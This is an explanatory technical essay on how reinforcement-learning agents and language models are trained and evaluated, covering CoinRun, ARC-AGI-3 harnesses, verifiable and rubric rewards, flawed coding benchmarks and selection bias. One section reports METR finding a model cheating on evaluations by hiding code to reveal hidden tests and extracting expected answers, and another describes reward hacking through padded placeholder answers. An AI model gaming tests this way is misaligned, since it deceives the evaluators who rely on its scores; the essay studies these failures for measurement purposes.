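The training algorithm would therefore have received the same rewards and made the same updates if the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level. Neither training on more levels of this kind nor testing on new ones would have distinguished the two goals, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the end get the same score on all of them. Watching the boat exposed the problem in CoastRunners, but watching these agents would not, because both run to the right and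 collect the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. This may not mean that it was often looking for the coin, because a character running to the right often touches the coin in passing, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent that ignores the coin would happen to touch it. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the agents may not have been completely indifferent to it.

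Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, and agents ran past it less often in the test as the share of these levels grew. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022), training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

These remedies only work if someone suspects that the coin's position matters. Cobbe and colleagues had described the aim as to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", and nobody had to decide whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level until someone moved the coin. Another remedy in *CoinRun*, an algorithm called ACE, continued to learn on levels with the coin moved, but received no reward there. Its developers report that it learned to go for the coin. Because ACE had trained on the new coin positions, only the reward in those levels was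 held out.

### ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, holds out whole games, whereas CoinRun and Procgen hold out levels of a known game. It mainly tests large language models. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use a few keys or select a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. A goal carried over from earlier games, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, is therefore of little use.

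According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the 135 games form three sets:

| Set | Games | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and companies' servers when it tests their models |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and a very few partners, for its competition |

The official scores come from the semi-private set. Testing a commercial model means sending these games to its provider, so the foundation accepts a small risk of leaks. It never puts scores from the public games on the official leaderboard, since a program can replay human moves and score 100%. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. As one check on novelty, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

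Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates from the published logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model uses a actions, the model scores

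S = (h/a)²,

with a limit slightly above 1 for models that beat the baseline. The printed formula would allow a maximum of 1.32, while the accompanying text gives 1.15. The baseline is the upper-median player, for example the third best of five who completed the level. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, divided by 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and 25% more on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its score for the game is

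(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64)/15 ≈ 23%.

A model that completed all five levels using twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. Very different performances can therefore get nearly the same score, and a score of 30% does not mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

The best score at launch was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, a model would earn about the same score by completing only the easy first level of four of the 55 games at human efficiency. When scores are this low, small changes can reorder the models. The launch figures in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%, using the second-best player out of ten as the baseline. The foundation's paper of April 2026 uses the more lenient baseline and puts Opus 4.6 first. But OpenAI's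 GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which a more lenient baseline alone cannot explain.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines the launch result with figures from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
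| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Part of such a rise could come from training on similar games. The foundation distinguishes overfitting to specific public games from overfitting to the genre, for example by training on large numbers of generated lookalikes. Keeping the test games secret prevents only direct training on them. The foundation believes that training on similar tasks had already affected the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use coloured grids stored as numbers. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

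Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on data from the genre, but the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning. Training data and better reasoning could both have contributed, and separating their effects would require interactive tasks unlike any puzzle game the model had trained on.

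### One model, two harnesses

To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that sends it the screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. The foundation first planned to publish official scores without any harness made for the task, because a skilled designer can build much of the solution into one. It had hired researchers to write general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, was then tested on the full public set. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. TR87 was not among the three games the researchers could see, although The Decoder describes it as a known game. The harness therefore helped on a game its designers had not seen, but it transferred very unevenly.

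Even the foundation's minimal setup involved a choice about what the model could remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

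OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Bigio and Sanders conclude that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommend testing with the settings people use in practice.

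The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first figure comes from the easier public games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. In a reply reported in the article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

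For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results under both conditions. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
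| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100. Under the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but without private reasoning, the model may write more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

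OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9%. Its results table compares that score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the official harness. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two changed settings that do not specifically target the benchmark. The 99.9% is therefore a legitimate result, but comparing it with the other two scores is unfair. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score and twice that of Opus 5. Its lead over Sol is also large with OpenAI's settings, since Sol reached only 38.3% on easier games.

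In ARC Prize's view, the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same simple interface. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them. It considers Astra a major advance but does not claim it is AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals.

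The Standard figure is better for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions against comparing people with a version of Astra that could write and run code, because the human testers had no such tools. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which the model can't do in the Standard harness unless it writes its thoughts down.

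## Language models: test-based rewards and held-out benchmarks

The language models that play ARC-AGI-3 first learn to predict text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a standard stage in training them to write code. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the result to determine the reward. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

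Many benchmarks check answers in the same way as the training reward, so training and evaluation differ mainly in their tasks, as with CoinRun's levels. But developers often make the training reward less strict so that learning is easier, for example by giving credit for code that passes only some of its tests. Where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice, they may have a second language model judge it.

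### When every attempt fails

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. The model makes G attempts, and attempt i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

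Suppose four attempts pass 3, 6, 6 and 9 of a task's 12 tests. If only a perfect result earns a reward, all four get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward is the share of tests passed, they get 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training favours the last attempt over the first.

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal with probability

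qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ,

the chance that all the attempts succeed or all fail. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that with eight attempts this is 43% for q = 0.1 and 66% for q = 0.05. For q = 0.01 it is 92%, so on very hard tasks almost all of the computation is wasted.

### 1,700 coding tasks and six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks that Surge AI built. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to change an existing codebase. In the other 700, it had to produce a specific result in a command-line environment, such as a working file or program, and hidden checks graded the result.

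For changes to existing code, the reward was the share of hidden tests of the new behaviour that the model passed, or zero if any test of existing behaviour failed. Passing 3 of 12 new tests and every old test gave a reward of 0.25, but passing all 12 and failing one of 100 old tests gave zero. The model therefore could not increase its reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

The benchmarks report the share of tasks solved outright, so partial credit for passing some of a task's tests is a shaped reward and could favour a model that solves fewer tasks. Suppose model A always passes 90% of the tests, while model B passes all of them on half the tasks and 60% on the rest. A gets an average reward of 0.9 and B gets 0.8, but A solves no tasks and B solves half of them.

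The researchers compared every training task with six benchmarks and found no overlap. They had collected the training tasks before four of the benchmarks came out. They also decided in advance to report the final checkpoint, and tuned no settings on the benchmarks. The benchmark tasks were therefore held out from both parameter updates and the choice of checkpoint and settings, at least in this stage of training. The task format was not held out, since the training tasks resemble those in two older benchmark families, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

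| Benchmark | Newer than the training tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Yes | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Yes | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Yes | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Yes | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

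Three of the six intervals include zero, and the largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, is a rise from 1 to 5 solved tasks out of 20. The combined evidence is stronger. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the newer benchmarks amount to three independent sets. If training had made no difference, the chance of seeing such an improvement in the pooled results from those three sets would be about 0.4%.

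Two of the "before" scores come from other organisations' tests. For DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues also tested the original model themselves and got 26.5%, so the published baseline, if anything, understates their gain. The trained model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, which they ran with harnesses it had not used in training.

The study has no comparison run with an all-or-nothing reward, so we can't tell how much partial credit contributed. Some indirect evidence suggests that partial credit suited the original model's weaknesses. In the 83 DeepSWE tasks that the original model failed, its median attempt passed 86% of the tests of new behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137. The benchmark counts the original model's attempt as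 a failure, but a similar result in training would earn a reward of 0.88.

Partial credit doesn't weaken the signal for completing a task once some attempt succeeds, because the algorithm, a relative of GRPO called GSPO, also divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight scores 1 and the other seven score 0.88, the best one has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the others had scored 0.

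### Training on word overlap, testing on exact match

In another study, partial credit beat an all-or-nothing reward even on the all-or-nothing measure. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a collection in which each answer requires linking two to four facts. The researchers compared three rewards:

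- Exact match: 1 if the answer has the same words as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Word overlap, or F1: the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer).
- Word overlap with a floor: the same, except that a properly formatted answer with no overlap earns 0.1.

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", the precision is 2/3 and the recall is 1, so

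F1 = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

Exact match gives this answer 0. But word overlap also gives 0.5 to "Pierre Curie", the wrong person. Word overlap is easier to learn from than exact match, but it is a less accurate measure of what the researchers want.

They trained three models with each reward, using three random seeds, and tested them every ten steps on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. Six of these benchmarks had supplied no training questions. The untrained model averaged 0.092 exact match. These are the best scores within the first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs completed:

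| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Word overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Word overlap with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

Training on exact match gave the lowest exact-match score with every seed. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that too many groups of attempts gave no training signal because every attempt in the group received the same reward. Early in training, only 4.5% to 4.8% of attempts were exact matches, so with five attempts per question, at least about 78% of groups would have received identical exact-match rewards. The researchers could not confirm this because they did not record how much rewards varied within groups.

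Exact match also gives the model no reason to prefer a wrong answer to no answer, because an attempt that reached the length limit without an answer scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. On the benchmarks that require several linked facts, models trained on exact match failed to complete 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for word overlap and 5.0% with the floor. Among completed attempts with two searches, the models trained on exact match were slightly more accurate than the others. Part of the benefit of the softer rewards may therefore have come from teaching the models to finish.

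However, Jayadas and colleagues picked each run's checkpoint by its exact-match score on the same seven benchmarks they reported. The six new benchmarks were held out from parameter updates but not from checkpoint selection, so every score in the table is the best of 18 tests and probably somewhat too high. They acknowledge this, and consider only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and word overlap at seed 44 to be clearly larger than the effect of selection.

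With only three seeds, the result could also be due to chance. If the rewards were equally good, exact match would come last with all three seeds one time in 27, or about 4%. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 11%. Exact match may also take longer to work. The exact-match run with seed 44 continued to step 310, where its score had risen from 0.249 to 0.318, higher than the 0.309 for word overlap with the floor.

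The training rewards could not have settled the comparison. At seed 44, the run with the floor reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but had the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, because the floor gives credit to well-formatted wrong answers.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Jayadas and colleagues cite one study of models with 7 billion parameters in which word overlap also did better than exact match. In another study, of models with 3 billion parameters or more, word overlap did worse because the models stopped giving final answers, and it did better only after the researchers added a penalty. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird likewise needed a separate reward only while its planning was limited, but these few studies don't show that model size explains the difference here.

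### A proxy judge and a gold judge

When no program can check answers, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring how reliable it remains during training takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, then trained a language model on a proxy's score and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants. This curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could train further before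 the gold score fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that where the peak falls must also depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. During training, GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold judge, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude was too expensive to grade every training answer, at 20 times the price per token.

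The medical test used 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The science test drew on the same collection of questions as the training set, and 335 of its 703 prompts also occurred in training, so Yang and colleagues reported results only for the other 368. The prompts, their rubrics and the gold judge were therefore all held out from training.

On the medical test, Qwen3-8B's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Meanwhile, the training reward rose above 90% for both subjects.

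A stricter gold judge could explain a gap between the two judges' scores, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The gold judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. In science, late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. Because these faults are visible without either judge, a real decline is the more likely explanation.

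### Hiding some of the criteria

A model that finds a shortcut to satisfying a general criterion, such as "well-organized", can use it on every prompt. To make this harder, Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. They scored all 16 attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The tests always used the full rubric.

Randomly removing criteria does not change, on average, which answer gets the higher reward, but it makes some rewards less predictable. Suppose one answer leads its group on a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4 points, while the second is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise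 slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion, though they treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

The table gives the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter model at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
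| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. With about half of them hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In the medical test, hiding 60% was slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

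The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. The 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria hidden was run twice. Its late medical scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric, so two runs of the same method can differ by as much as the largest medical gain in the study. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the larger model are better evidence.

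Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If two such criteria are each removed independently with 50% probability, both disappear only 25% of the time, and otherwise the model still earns credit for the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together. This raised the late gold score in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter model in the medical test, was measured against the run that scored 23.1%, and it disappears when measured against the earlier run that scored 26.2%.

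One could also stop training when the gold score peaks, since the peak was almost as high without hidden criteria. But finding the peak requires the gold judge, whose score would then be used to select the model. Hiding criteria makes the stopping point less important, although the researchers did use the gold score to compare different amounts of hiding.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

A held-out benchmark can contain flawed problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public Python projects. The model must fix a reported fault in each, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove flawed ones.

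OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

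The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

Models can pass some of the faulty tests if they have seen the solutions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. Tests for unstated details therefore favour models that have memorised the answers.

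OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later found problems with that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Engineers who reviewed them separately found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

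These faults can lower or raise scores, since some tests reject correct code and others check too little and accept incomplete code. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points to a model's score, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Models may have passed those tasks through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

SWE-Bench Pro was also one of Mehta and colleagues' six benchmarks. Its faults affect their before-and-after comparison less than the absolute scores, since both versions of the model faced the same tasks. Their result for the three newer sets does not depend on SWE-Bench Pro. Similar faults in training tasks would do more damage, because a test that accepts incomplete code would reward the model for writing it.

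### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test result can also be ambiguous because a model gets around the test. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

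The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which could underestimate the model if it would have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass the check by any means, and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out avoids counting them either way, but it leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for such a capable model.

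METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, it concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR warns that further training could make models better at avoiding detection, so a lower rate of detected cheating would not necessarily mean that a later model was more honest. OpenAI does not let the graders used in training see the model's reasoning text, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

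## How repeated evaluation turns into training, and how to limit it

A model that extracts a task's hidden tests gets information from the evaluation all at once. More often, the information reaches a system gradually, as people and programs change something in response to its scores. One such change usually does little harm, but a test that has guided hundreds of decisions is in effect part of the training.

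### Six paths from the measure back to the system

The table runs from the strongest path to the weakest:

| Path | Example | What would count as separation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The game result in AlphaGo's self-play | Opponents, tasks or a scoring rule that no parameter update uses |
| Choice of data generator | AlphaGo Zero's 400-game gate | A final test against players that took no part in the gate |
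| Automatic tuning | Win rate shaping the reward weights in Capture the Flag | Maps and opponents that the search never used |
| Choice of checkpoint | Agent57's highest score during training | A checkpoint chosen in advance, or new episodes for the chosen one |
| Researchers' design decisions | MEME's settings, tuned on eight of its test games | A test that the designers see only after they freeze the design |
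| Publication | SWE-bench Verified fixes that models had memorised | New or private tasks |

The order reflects how much information each path usually carries. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a limit on how much this information can increase the risk of a misleading score. Suppose that any agent chosen without looking at the test has at most a probability β of getting a misleadingly high score on it. If the developers first receive k bits of information from the test, the probability for the agent they choose is at most 2ᵏβ.

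For example, suppose the test consists of 5,000 independent games, and a win rate is misleading if it is more than 5 percentage points too high. For an agent chosen in advance, a standard inequality gives β ≤ e⁻²⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Choosing the best of 100 existing checkpoints uses at most 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), which raises this limit on β to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still negligible. An exact number of wins out of 5,000 can carry 12.3 bits. If the developers design new agents in response to such scores, the limit exceeds 1 after three scores and no longer guarantees anything. If they receive only yes-or-no answers, the limit exceeds 1 after 37 answers. This is a worst case, since real developers rarely use feedback so efficiently, but it explains why coarse answers protect a test better than exact scores.

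The order can also change. For example, publishing test problems can lead directly to gradient updates if the problems enter the training data of a later language model.

When a learned judge supplies the reward, a benchmark can also leak into training through the judge. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a reward model for agents that operate computers, identifies three places where a benchmark could leak into the judge: its training data, the search for its prompts and the regression that produces its scores. To limit leakage through the training data, the developers used no task with the same goal as a task in the benchmarks or in the agents' own training. They also compared candidate prompts on fixed sets of examples, including about 20 that people had annotated, and never on the benchmark's answers.

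### The luckiest of many equal candidates

Selection inflates a score even when nobody designs anything in response to it. Suppose k equally good candidates each take a test, and their measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest score is too high by

c(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

standard errors, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. If the candidates' true win rate is 50%, the winner's score is too high by these amounts, in percentage points:

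| Candidates | c(k) | 100 games each | 400 games each | 10,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 adds less than one standard error. The number of games matters more, because the standard error is inversely proportional to its square root.

Checkpoints from the same run are often similar, so if they all play the same test levels, they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. The errors in their scores are then correlated, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the best of 100 checkpoints looks 1.25 standard errors too good instead of 2.5. If each checkpoint plays its own random episodes, the errors are independent and the inflation is as large as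 for unrelated networks, even when the checkpoints are similar.

Real candidates differ in strength, so choosing the one with the highest score usually brings a real gain too. Suppose the true win rates of ten checkpoints average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each checkpoint plays 100 games, which adds an error of about 5 points. The measured win rates then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, and the highest averages 50 + 1.54 × 7.1 ≈ 60.9%. Half of the excess over 50% is luck, so the chosen checkpoint's true win rate averages only 55.4%. That is still better than a random checkpoint's, but reporting 60.9% would overstate it by more than 5 points.

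Developers can fix this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes and reporting only the second result. In this example, the new result would average 55.4%, with a standard error of 1 point over 2,500 games. If the developers dislike the result and go back for the runner-up, they have used the new episodes for selection too and need another set.

### Training runs as the sample

Testing a trained network on new episodes measures how good that network is, but not how good a network the same training method would produce next time. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the training with different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data.

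Results can differ widely between runs. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained SmolVLA, a robot-control model, on the same 200 demonstrations with four different seeds. Each of the four networks made ten attempts to pick up a ball, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of those attempts. A researcher who had trained only the network that moved the arm all ten times would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and testing it further would not have revealed one.

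With few runs, only large differences between two methods stand out from the noise. The table gives the smallest difference in average score that passes a standard t-test at the 5% level, in units of the standard deviation between runs:

| Runs per method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 |

In the Atari game Private Eye, Agent57's scores had a spread of 29,515 points. If that is the standard deviation between runs, two equally variable methods with three runs each would have to differ by about 67,000 points for the difference to be statistically significant. That is almost as much as the human score of 69,571. Researchers would need about 63 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Averaging over many games reduces the noise, but the result then depends on how researchers combine the scores.

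Picking the best run also adds selection bias. If a paper reports the best of five runs for a new method and the average run for an old one, the new method gains 1.16 standard deviations from selection alone.

### Overfitting the environment

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In data overfitting, a trained network fits one sample of data, which fresh episodes from a simulator can reveal. In environment overfitting, designers adapt the learning algorithm itself to the environment in which they test it. After enough attempts, their choices of learning rate, starting values and how the agent represents what it sees suit that environment and perhaps no other.

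Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, provides an extreme example. An "algorithm" that contained the best policy from the start would beat every algorithm that has to learn it. Testing on new episodes would not expose the trick, because the policy works in all of them.

A simulator makes this kind of overfitting easier because designers can try as many designs as they like and gradually remove all uncertainty about the test. In supervised learning, they have only a limited dataset and remain uncertain about the source it came from.

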